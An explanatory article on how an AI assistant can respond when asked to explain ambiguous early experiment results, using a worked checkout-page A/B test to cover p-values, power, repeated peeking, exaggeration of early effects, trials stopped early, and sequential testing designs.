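# When an AI Assistant Should Decline to Interpret Ambiguous Early Data

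## What counts as ambiguous early data, and what can an assistant do when asked about it?

Early data are results that someone looks at before a study reaches its planned sample size, or results from a study too small to answer the question people ask of it. They are ambiguous when a real effect and chance would each produce such results fairly often. People bring these results to AI assistants (chat programs and agents that run on large language models) and ask for an explanation. An assistant can nearly always give one, and it will usually sound sensible, but whether there is an effect to explain is a separate statistical question.

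Ambiguous early data often comes from A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the outcomes. Suppose an online shop tests a redesigned checkout page. On day two, 40 of the 1,000 users who saw the old page (the control group) have bought something, compared with 54 of the 1,000 who saw the new one (the variant group). The product manager gives an assistant these four numbers and asks why the variant is winning.

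AI assistants are routinely asked to interpret early data. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta with their A/B tests. Of the requests it receives, 45% are to fetch and analyse results, 20% are for health checks, and 15% are about what a metric means. Users can also schedule a prompt to run automatically, and the paper gives the example of a team that wants a report every morning with anything unusual flagged. An agent on that schedule reads the results of every test on its second day.

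### The arithmetic on day two

Conversion, the share of users who buy, is 4.0% in the control group and 5.4% in the variant group. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, or a 35% lift relative to the control group. The 35% is the figure people are most likely to report to senior management. Both figures are correct, and both are based on 14 extra buyers.

A difference of 14 buyers could be sampling noise, the variation that comes from which users happened to arrive and what they did. Suppose the two pages sell equally well, and 4.7% of visitors buy in the long run, the rate across all 2,000 users so far. Simulating that situation would produce null data, meaning data in which the effect someone is looking for does not exist. Groups of 1,000 would contain 47 buyers on average, and about 95% of groups would contain between 34 and 60. The observed 40 and 54 are both well inside that range.

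The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured difference and the true one. Here it is √(0.040 × 0.960/1,000 + 0.054 × 0.946/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the observed gap is about 1.5 standard errors. That gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, of about 0.14. If the pages sold equally well, about one test in seven would still show a gap at least this large in either direction by day two.

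People often misread the 0.14 as the probability that the new page is useless. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret such numbers. The studies had more than 15,000 participants in total and found misreadings in every group. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation assumes nobody chose the analysis because of its result. A product manager who asks on day two because the variant is ahead has already weakened that assumption, and checking the results repeatedly weakens it further.

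Most teams call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. When there is no real effect, about 5% of tests will still pass that rule, even if each is checked only once, at the planned end. These results are false positives. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) defines the error as launching a feature that does not improve conversion. The day-two result does not meet even the 0.05 threshold.

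The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to +3.3 points. These are the effect sizes compatible with the data at that level, and intervals computed this way would contain the true difference in 95% of valid repetitions. If the control's true rate is 4%, the interval runs from a loss of about a tenth of sales to a gain of about four fifths. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores a model's predictions against 318 past website tests, counts a test as inconclusive when this interval includes zero, as it does here. The checkout test would also have been too short for the benchmark, which excluded all 94 candidate tests that had run for 21 days or less.

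Inconclusive does not mean that the pages are equally good. A test this small would miss most real improvements. Power, or the detection rate, measures how often a test finds a real effect of a given size, and Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the common rule for planning a test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors out for four in five tests to reach significance. For a purchase rate of 4%, σ² is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. A 10% relative lift would raise the rate to 4.4%, so δ is 0.004 and n is 38,400. The fuller formula, which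 uses a separate variance for each group, gives about 39,500. Kohavi and colleagues consider 10% an optimistic lift to expect from a single change, and detecting a smaller one would take far more users.

The 1,000 users per group on day two are about 2.5% of the full sample. A test of that size has about a 7% chance of detecting a 10% lift. Even if the new page raised sales by 35%, the result would be significant only about a third of the time. Greenland and colleagues warn that large effects can be "drowned in noise" in this way. At the shop's current 500 users per group a day, the full sample would take about eleven weeks. Busier sites can move faster. Tests at Airbnb usually run for three weeks, according to *JourneyFormer* (2026), a paper on the company's ranking models.

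### Three requests in one question

"Why is the variant winning?" combines three questions that need different evidence: what the numbers are, whether the difference is real, and what caused it. Leek and Peng (2015, *Science*) sort data analyses into six types, from simple description to deterministic mechanism, and say that the most common error in data analysis is mistaking the type of question.

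The assistant can say what the numbers are on day two, in full, provided that the logging works. That proviso deserves a check. The agent at Meta once took ten minutes to trace an odd metric to double-counting on days when experiment versions rotated, as Daley and colleagues report. Description does not have to wait for significance, though language models have been known to make it wait. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, told twelve models, most of them from 2024, about a study in which one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, and asked which statement best summarised the results. The p-value has no bearing on which average is larger, yet several models changed their answer as it moved past 0.05 or 0.10. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose "no different" 770 times in 3,000 when the options lacked a reminder that they concerned only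 the people in the study. (Without the reminder the wording leaves some room for a more general reading, but on no reading do the data show that the groups were the same.)

The difference is real if the new page would keep selling more to people who have not visited yet, and on day two nobody knows whether it would.

The question of what caused the difference is harder to classify, because randomisation answers part of it. Chance alone decided who saw which page, so if the difference is real, the page produced it, barring a fault in the assignment or the logging. Randomisation does not show which part of the redesign was responsible or what behaviour it changed. The shop compared two whole pages, so it cannot separate the effect of a shorter form from that of a more visible button, even with the full 39,500 users per group. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) distinguishes forward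 questions, about the effects of a chosen cause, from reverse questions, about the causes of an observed effect, and treats forward questions as easier to answer. In practice, people make progress on a reverse question by turning it into forward ones. For instance, the shop could test a page on which only the form is shorter.

A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true and that something relevant explains it, according to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions*. The question does not arise if the speakers' background knowledge does not establish the topic. If the topic is true but nothing relevant explains it, the question arises but has no answer. The encyclopedia gives the example of a disease that strikes one of ten equally exposed patients at random, where it may be impossible to say why that patient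 got it.

If the product manager is asking why the new page sells better in general, the question assumes something not yet established, so there is no why-question to answer. If the manager is asking why it sold better among these 2,000 users, it did, since 54 is more than 40, but there may be no explanation beyond luck. Attributing the difference to the page requires first establishing that the new page sells better in general.

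The assistant also can't simply correct the premise. Philosophers call the denial of a question's presupposition a corrective answer, and on day two "the new page is no better" would have as little support as an explanation of why it is better. The assistant has to convey that the premise is open, and there is some evidence that models do this poorly. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put about 13,000 claims to models in increasingly loaded wording, from a neutral query to a demand for an article supporting the claim. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. For claims with a mixed verdict, the closest match to day two, the accurate response was to take no side, and the same models did so only 4–18% of the time. These were models of late 2025 answering questions about health,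 science and general knowledge, so the rates do not carry over to sales figures, though the tendency to take a side may well do so.

Challenging every premise by reflex also causes problems. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that methods for catching false presuppositions lead to poor answers to ordinary questions, because their fact-checking step tends to reject whatever it cannot prove.

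The question also leaves the contrast unstated. People who ask why something happened mean "rather than something else", and Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, found that listeners infer the alternative mainly from what they think could have happened instead. The four language models they tested did so less consistently. The product manager may wonder why the variant leads rather than trails, having expected the old page to win, or why it leads by 35% when the team had hoped for 5%. The assistant has a decent answer to the second question on day two, which is that small samples often produce large gaps whatever the true effect is.

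### The range of replies

Six kinds of reply are open to the assistant, and several of them combine.

| Reply | What the product manager might read | What it commits the assistant to |
|---|---|---|
| Explain as if the effect were real | The shorter form removes friction, so more users finish. | A real effect and its cause |
| Explain with hedges | It is early, but the shorter form is probably removing friction. | The same, with less stated confidence |
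| Report numbers and uncertainty only | 5.4% against 4.0%; the difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.5 to +3.3 points. | The arithmetic |
| Ask about the plan | How many users did the team plan for, and what lift did it hope to detect? | Nothing yet |
| Defer to a named date or sample size | The variant is 14 buyers ahead, which chance could easily produce. The result will be readable at 39,500 users per group. | The arithmetic, and a point at which a verdict falls due |
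| Refuse | These results are not open to interpretation. | Nothing |

Explaining the lead as if it were real is overreading, which means stating an effect, a cause or a certainty that the data do not support. Software did this before chat assistants existed. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) mentions commercial data tools, such as Tableau, that offered to explain why a value was extreme, and observes that such systems occasionally give unreasonable answers. Hedging an explanation tends to qualify the wrong claim, even though it looks more careful. For example, "Probably the shorter form" expresses doubt about the cause but not about whether there is an effect.

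Deferral means reporting what the data show but withholding a verdict or explanation until specified further evidence arrives. A flat refusal leaves the product manager without even the numbers. Such a refusal is a form of abstention, or giving no answer, which is what most benchmarks of this behaviour measure. Deferral is harder for the assistant because it needs an end point, and the four pasted numbers don't include one. The assistant has to ask for the plan or state its own assumption, because a figure such as 39,500 users per group is right only for someone who cares about a 10% lift.

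Engineers have already built deferral into an automated procedure. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that run experiments on recommender systems, including a monitoring agent that checks whether a test has run for its minimum number of days. This agent then waits, passes the test on for a decision, or raises an alert because a metric has got worse. Anyone who withholds a verdict on an early gain can still pay attention to signs of harm, though these are as noisy as early signs of success.

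The right reply depends on what the user is about to do with it and on where the data come from. For example, an app's daily engagement jumps one Tuesday, and someone asks an assistant why. With no control group or planned sample, the assistant can only compare the jump with the normal variation of earlier days. In another case, a pilot trial ends with most of its twelve participants improved, and the investigator asks why the treatment works. The trial is over, so waiting would add no data, and only a larger trial could settle whether the treatment works at all.

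## How badly can early results mislead?

Product teams rarely meet the assumptions behind the checkout test's p-value of 0.14. They check results every day, compare many metrics and ask about whichever test is ahead, and each habit makes a misleading result more likely. Even without these habits, when the sample is small and the true effect is modest, any early result large enough to count as significant must greatly overstate the effect.

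### Checking more than once

Suppose again that the two checkout pages sell equally well. A team that tests the difference halfway through as well as at the end has two chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the false positive rate would rise from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. But the second test includes all the data from the first, so the two often give false positives together, and the combined rate is about 8%. Each further test raises the rate a little more, because the measured difference fluctuates as new users arrive, and a team that stops at the first significant result will report a false positive if any one test is significant.

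The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published tables of these rates in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for equally spaced looks at two equally good treatments:

| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

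With 1,000 looks the rate passes one half, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. A simulation cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives 14.3% for five looks, in line with the table. The figures assume a normally distributed outcome and run somewhat high for yes-or-no outcomes in tiny samples. In Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a simulation that tested a fair coin after every flip raised a false alarm within 100 flips about 23% of the time. (With few flips, no cut-off gives an error rate of exactly 5%, so each test is a bit stricter than its label.)

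If a team tested the checkout pages daily for up to the full eleven weeks (79 looks) and stopped at the first significant difference, it would have roughly a 35% chance of declaring a winner even if the pages were identical.

McPherson explained this problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note with making the problem clear to people without statistical training. Pocock meanwhile surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that results were analysed before the end in 33 of them. Of the 38 trials for which he got an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none.

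Pocock also shows how results can change between looks at the data, using a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After 25 patients, tumours had shrunk in 45% of those on one combination and 21% of those on the other. Ten months later, the rates were 47% and 45%. By the end, with 126 patients, they were 53% and 34%, with a p-value below 0.05. Anyone asked to explain the results at each point would have had to explain a big benefit, then almost none, then a big benefit again. Pocock called the final difference "interesting but inconclusive" because a trial with five looks needs a stricter threshold than 0.05.

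Peeking at the data more often also raises the chance of detecting a real effect. Some test designs keep much of that advantage while holding the false positive rate at 5%.

### Errors of size and direction

Now suppose the new page really does raise the sales rate by 10%, from 4.0% to 4.4%. A significant result on day two would correctly indicate an effect, but the estimate of its size would be badly wrong, and sometimes the direction would be too.

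*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of how badly a statistically significant estimate can mislead. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. Both require an assumed true effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study. Using the observed 35% lift would be circular, because that estimate is in doubt.

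For the checkout test on day two, the calculation goes like this:

1. The true difference is 0.4 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the truth lies only 0.45 standard errors from zero.
2. The 1.96 standard errors needed for significance come to 1.76 points. Against a 4% purchase rate that is a 44% lift, or 4.4 times the true one.
3. The chance of a significant result in favour of the new page is 6.5%, and the chance of one in favour of the old page is 0.8%. Together they make up the power, about 7%.
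4. Of the significant results, 0.8 in every 7.3 point the wrong way, which is about 11%.

In 1,000 repetitions of the test, 65 would correctly favour the new page, 8 would favour the old one, and the rest would be inconclusive. The significant results would overstate the size of the effect by a factor of 5.3 on average, and none could be close to its true size. If the team ignored significance and picked whichever page was ahead, it would pick the worse one about a third of the time.

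The same arithmetic, for a single look on each of four days, shows how these errors fade:

| Day | Users per group | Power | Average overstatement in significant results | Significant results pointing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 7% | 5.3 times | 11% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 40 | 20,000 | 51% | 1.4 times | under 0.01% |
| 79 | 39,500 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

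As a study's statistical power increases, errors about the direction of an effect become rare sooner than errors about its size. Gelman and Carlin consider direction errors a danger when power is below 10%, and size errors a danger when it is below 50%.

In a small sample, only a large estimate can reach significance, whatever the true effect is, so a significant result doesn't show that the effect is strong. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a published finding, from 2,972 survey respondents, that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of about one point or less. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a study like this would exaggerate it about eightfold and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

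The psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these measures help neither to design studies properly nor to interpret results. One difficulty is that the answer depends heavily on the assumed effect, and a sceptic can always assume a smaller one. If the true lift were 2% instead of 10%, about 40% of significant day-two results would point the wrong way, and all of them would overstate the lift at least twentyfold. Gelman seldom selects results by significance and so rarely needs the calculations, but still recommends them to others in a reply beneath Lakens's blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025).

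The dispute matters only somewhat for the checkout test. Lakens prefers to teach the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, which here is the 44% lift from step 2. A product manager who knows that only lifts above 44% could be significant on day two already understands most of the warning, without having to assume anything about the true lift.

### Asking about whichever result is ahead

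The product manager selected the checkout test's 35% lift by asking about it because the variant was winning. The significance filter did not select it, since the lift is not significant.

Any measured difference is the true difference plus noise. Results picked for being high have, on average, noise that pushed them up. The next batch of users brings fresh noise that averages zero, so the difference tends to shrink. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even when nobody makes a mistake. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) describes the medical version as stopping a trial at a "random high".

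How much shrinkage to expect depends on how large true effects usually are. Suppose the true differences produced by this shop's redesigns vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the measurement has a standard error of s. If both follow normal distributions, then

expected true difference = observed difference × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose τ is 0.2 percentage points, so that most redesigns change sales by less than 5% either way. On day two, s is 0.95 points and the fraction is about 0.04, so the best estimate of the new page's lift is 1.5%, not the observed 35%. If the same gap persisted over the full 39,500 users per group, the fraction would be 0.64 and the best estimate about 22%. This value of τ is invented, but a team with a record of past tests can estimate its own.

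Picking out the leader from several tests makes the problem worse. If the shop runs 20 tests of changes that do nothing, each with 1,000 users per group and a 4% purchase rate, the variant furthest ahead will lead by about 1.6 percentage points on average. That is more than the checkout page's lead of 1.4 points. So before interpreting that lead, an assistant would want to know how many other tests the manager could have asked about.

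### Many metrics and many subgroups

The same selection happens inside a single test. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one false positive, according to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*. Twenty have a 64% chance. Dashboard metrics usually overlap (people who buy have also added something to a basket), which lowers the combined rate somewhat. This reduction doesn't apply to subgroups that share no users.

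Suppose an analyst splits the checkout test by two types of device, five countries, and new or returning customers. That makes 20 cells, each with about 50 users and two or three buyers per page. Even if the pages are equally good, there is about a two in three chance that at least one cell will show five or more buyers on one page and one or none on the other. The analyst can easily write "The redesign works for returning mobile customers in Spain" and explain why, without the reader ever seeing the other 19 cells.

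A standard remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with five subgroups a p-value must fall below 0.01. *Multiple significance tests* illustrates the need for it with a trial of elderly patients leaving hospital. The trial found no significant difference overall but did find one among women aged 75–79 living alone. Such a specific group implies that the patients were split by sex, age band and household, and each split multiplies the number of subgroups where a difference could have appeared.

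The correction works only if you know how many comparisons there were. Shaffer's *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who complained in 1843 that one can divide a population by an unlimited number of features. An AI agent can work through dozens of these divisions in a minute, and a standing request to flag anything unusual, like the one from the team at Meta, calls for this kind of search.

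### Trials that stopped early

The best field evidence comes from medicine, where researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the treatment looks good, and others then run similar trials to the end. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 143 trials that were stopped for this reason. They had recorded a median of 66 events, such as deaths or infections, and reported a median risk reduction of 47%. Trials with fewer events were much more likely to report large effects, and the review advises clinicians to be sceptical of such results. For comparison, the checkout test has 94 events, which are purchases, on day two.

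A trial may stop early because the treatment works very well, so a large effect in a stopped trial doesn't by itself prove exaggeration. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 stopped trials with 424 completed trials on the same 63 questions. The relative risk (the risk under treatment divided by the risk without it) in stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in completed ones. Where completed trials found a 20% reduction in risk, stopped trials would typically report about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit. The gap was widest when the stopped trial had fewer than 500 events. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the number of events was taken into account.

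The true effect of a drug in a real trial is unknown, so Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known effects. They assumed that half of new drugs do nothing, 39% reduce risk by around 15%, a few reduce it much more, and 5% cause harm. Each trial had one interim look, with a strict threshold for stopping. Just under 5% of the trials stopped, and these reported a median risk reduction of 55% when the true median was 39%. Fewer than 1% of the stopped trials involved a harmful drug. This fits the checkout table, where tests of every strength misjudge the size of an effect but only the very weakest get its direction wrong.

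Early stopping explains only part of the overstatement. When Liu and Garrison ran the same kind of trial to its planned end with no interim look, significant results still overstated the benefit by a median of 5 percentage points, compared with 15 when trials stopped early. Sung, Siegel and colleagues (2008), in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, found a similar pattern in published trials of fracture treatment chosen only for having significant results. The average reported risk reduction was 73% in trials with 25 events or fewer and 16% in those with more than 75, although the second group had only two trials.

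In Liu and Garrison's simulation, keeping the overstatement below 5 points took about 250 events. That number doesn't carry over to websites, because redesigns usually have much smaller effects than successful drugs. The checkout test's full sample would contain about 3,300 purchases.

### Does early stopping distort the whole record?

Several statisticians thought the comparison by Bassler and colleagues was unfair. Trials enter the "stopped" group because their results are high, and Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) likened the method to moving patients who did well into the treatment group after the fact. In the same exchange of letters, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, so it makes little sense to call a subset of its results biased. If reviewers average all the trials, stopped and completed, the high and low results should roughly cancel, but leaving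 out the stopped trials would introduce bias.

Suppose the true lift in the checkout test is 10%, and many shops run the same test with one planned look halfway, at 19,750 users per group. They stop if the new page is significantly ahead then, and otherwise continue to 39,500. About half of the tests stop early, and these report an average lift of 14%. The other half average 8%, because only tests with an unlucky start run to the end. Weighting each test by its number of users gives an average of 10%, the true lift.

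So the critics are right about the procedure. They are also right that comparing stopped tests with completed ones overstates the problem, since 14 against 8 looks worse than 14 against 10. Bassler and colleagues had made the fairer comparison in a secondary analysis, which compared the stopped trials with all trials combined. The ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85, a smaller but still substantial exaggeration.

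The cancelling also requires that the other tests exist and carry enough weight. Briel and colleagues report that stopped trials supplied more than 40% of the weight in over a third of the meta-analyses that included them, which is more than expected in theory. One possible reason is that an apparent success discourages further research. Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues (2013), in *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, call this a "freezing effect" and set out a plan to measure it. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefit, but they point to statistical methods that correct for this and to the ethical problem of continuing to withhold a lifesaving treatment.

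Unlike a reviewer with 63 questions and hundreds of trials, the product manager has only one checkout test. If the team ships the new page because of an early lead, no later tests will pull the average back down, and the quarterly report will show the 14%, or a much larger figure if the team ships on day two.

### How companies stop their A/B tests

Companies often stop experiments at a high point in the results. Ron Berman, Christophe Van den Bulte and two colleagues studied daily results from more than 2,100 experiments that companies ran in 2014 on Optimizely, an A/B testing platform. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, 57% of the marketers watched their results and stopped when the test reached 90% significance. This is a form of p-hacking, which means varying the analysis, time window or outcome until a result looks significant.

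The researchers estimated that this raised the share of false discoveries from 30% to 42%. That share is the fraction of declared winners that have no real effect, so unlike the false positive rate, it depends on how many of the tested ideas work. If 700 of 1,000 changes do nothing, 70 of them will pass a 90% threshold. If 160 of the 300 real effects also pass, 30% of the declared winners are false even without peeking. Peeking adds both true and false winners, but mostly false ones when most ideas do nothing, and Van den Bulte says that the great majority of commercial tests involve changes with no effect at all.

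These experiments are twelve years old, and Optimizely has since added safeguards against this error, so the 57% may not describe current practice. But the incentives the study identified remain. An agency testing its own campaign, or an employee reporting to a manager, gains more from a winner than from an inconclusive test. The researchers also partly blamed weak statistical training.

### Why small samples convince people

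Training helps less than one might hope. In their 1971 paper *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people expect a small sample to resemble the population almost as closely as a large one does. The title plays on the law of large numbers, which applies only to large samples.

Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists at academic meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a significant result (z = 2.23, or 2.23 standard errors from zero). They then asked how likely a further group of 10 people was to give a significant result on its own, by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%. If the first experiment had measured the effect perfectly, halving the sample would reduce the expected z to 2.23/√2, or 1.58, just short of the 1.645 required, so the probability would be slightly under 50%. Allowing for regression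 to the mean makes it lower still.

People who trust small samples this much will look for causes where there are none. Statistics Done Wrong's *Stopping rules and regression to the mean* gives the example of kidney cancer in the United States, where the counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural ones in the Midwest, South and West. These counties have few residents, so one or two cases are enough to move a county from one end of the list to the other. Someone who looked only at the counties with the lowest rates could easily attribute them to cleaner air, more exercise or less stress.

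## When can a running experiment be read before it ends?

A team can check a test repeatedly and still keep the false positive rate at 5% if it decides in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look. Statisticians have several ways of setting these thresholds, some much stricter early on than others. None of them justifies drawing a conclusion from the checkout test on day two.

### One planned look

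The simplest plan is to fix the sample size and test the difference once, at the end. For the checkout test, that means 39,500 users per group and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors on day 79. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that this test has the most power for a given sample size. But the team must guess the size of the effect before it has any data. If the guess is too small, the experiment runs longer than necessary, and if it is too large, the test will probably miss the real effect.

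A fixed plan still lets the team read anything that doesn't compare the two groups. On day two, 94 of all 2,000 users have bought something, which is 4.7%. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines for drug regulators, would allow a trial to use a pooled figure like this to revise its sample size. Its draft guideline, ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), covers trials that plan in advance to change course on the basis of interim results. If 4.7% were the true rate, the planning formula would ask for about 32,400 users per group instead of 38,400. (With only 94 purchases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 5.6%, so the shop should wait before revising anything.)

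ICH warns that changing the sample size because of the difference between the groups can more than double the false positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change. A product manager who extends a nearly significant test by "one more week" makes this mistake.

### Several planned looks

A group sequential design analyses the data at planned points and sets a stricter threshold for each. Pocock, who surveyed the 40 cancer trials, proposed using the same threshold every time. With five looks it is 2.41 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.016. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published an alternative in 1979 that starts out very strict and relaxes almost to 1.96 by the end. This is how the two would apply to the checkout test, in standard errors from zero:

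| Day | Users per group | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7,900 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 32 | 15,800 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 48 | 23,700 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 31,600 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 79 | 39,500 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The O'Brien-Fleming thresholds require one page to lead by about 115 buyers at every look. Pocock's threshold requires a lead of about 60 at the first look and about 135 at the last.

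To keep 80% power against a 10% lift, Pocock's design needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than the fixed plan's, and O'Brien and Fleming's needs one about 3% larger. But both designs can stop early, and if the lift really is 10%, either one stops after about 32,000 users per group on average.

A final p-value of 0.03 would count as significant in a fixed test and under O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, but not under Pocock's. This is a large part of why trial statisticians have tended to prefer O'Brien-Fleming. Its boundaries also make very early stops rare, and those stops exaggerate the estimated effect the most. No boundary removes the exaggeration completely, so ICH asks for estimates and confidence intervals that account for the possibility of an early stop.

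### Spending the error rate

The original versions of these designs fix the number and spacing of the looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced a more flexible method called alpha spending (alpha being the permitted false positive rate). It treats the 5% as a budget. A function α(t) gives the amount that the test may have spent by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in, rising from zero at the start to 0.05 at the end. The version that imitates O'Brien-Fleming is

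α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The test may have spent about 0.009% by a quarter of the way through, 0.56% by halfway and 2.4% by three quarters. At each look, the team subtracts what was available at the previous look and sets the threshold so that, if there is no effect, the chance of crossing for the first time at this look equals the remainder. The team can add or move looks as long as it doesn't time them according to the results.

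On day two, t is 1,000/39,500, or 0.025. The threshold at a first look is 1.96/√t, or 12.3 standard errors, and the observed difference is 1.48 standard errors. To reach the threshold, the new page would need to lead by about 110 buyers, and it leads by 14. A lead of 110 this early would be a reason to check the logging for errors.

The spending function that imitates Pocock is more generous early on:

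α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

It allows 0.21% by day two, which gives a threshold of 3.07. The new page had 54 buyers against the control group's 40, and it would have needed 72 to reach that threshold.

The four numbers the product manager pasted aren't enough to calculate either threshold, because both depend on t, which depends on how many users the team planned for.

### Reading at any time

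Web teams often check results whenever they like. Johari and colleagues adapt the p-value to this practice. If there is no effect, the chance that their always-valid p-value is at or below 0.05 when the team stops is at most 5% under any stopping rule, including one that depends on the data. A manager could check every hour and stop at the first value below 0.05 without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

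The method starts from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under a given effect with how probable they are under no effect. Since nobody knows the true effect, the test averages this ratio over a range of possible effects. Let d be the observed difference and s its standard error, and suppose the possible effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. The average is then

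Λ = √(s²/(s² + τ²)) × exp(τ²d² / (2s²(s² + τ²)))

The threshold for declaring an effect is Λ = 20, which is 1/0.05. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far, capped at 1.

A threshold of 20 is enough because, if there is no effect, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt. Its expected value after the next user is the same as its value now. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, a plan to quit at that point would leave them with more than £1 on average, which is impossible if the games are fair. So if there is no effect, Λ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks.

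The same argument produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals updated as data arrive. There is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true difference, whereas the usual guarantee covers only one interval at one planned time. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe an Adobe service that reports these intervals, which they tried on simulated data and thousands of real experiments.

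For the checkout test, suppose τ is 0.2 percentage points, the invented figure for this shop's past redesigns. On day two, Λ is 1.03, the always-valid p-value is 0.98, and the confidence sequence runs from −9.8 to +12.6 points. This interval is almost uninformative, since a purchase rate of 4% can't fall by 9.8 points. A team that cared mainly about day two could have chosen a larger τ beforehand to make that day's interval as narrow as possible. Even then, it would run from −1.5 to +4.3 points, wider than the ordinary interval of −0.5 to +3.3.

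This freedom can require a larger sample. With τ at 0.2 points, the threshold after 39,500 users per group is about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% lift, the shop would have to be prepared to run the test to about 69,000 users per group. It would use about 45,000 on average, so the fixed plan needs fewer users if the team has guessed the lift correctly. If the true lift were 20%, the always-valid test would finish after about 18,500 on average, less than half the fixed sample.

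Johari and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage. When the size of the effect is uncertain, their test can match the power of a fixed test with a much smaller average sample, though the proof assumes a very strict error threshold and a great deal of data. In their simulations, a value of τ wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened tests by less than 5%, and one wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled their length. Johari advised Optimizely and the other two authors worked there, so all three had a stake in the method. The method went live on a commercial platform with thousands of clients in January 2015, just after the period covered by the study of marketers who stopped at 90% significance.

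### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians think that it doesn't. A Bayesian analysis starts with prior odds that an effect exists and updates them with the data:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by the probability of the data if there isn't. It doesn't depend on what the team would have done if the data had come out differently. Two analysts with the same prior and the same data from 2,000 users should reach the same conclusion, even if one planned a single look and the other checked every hour.

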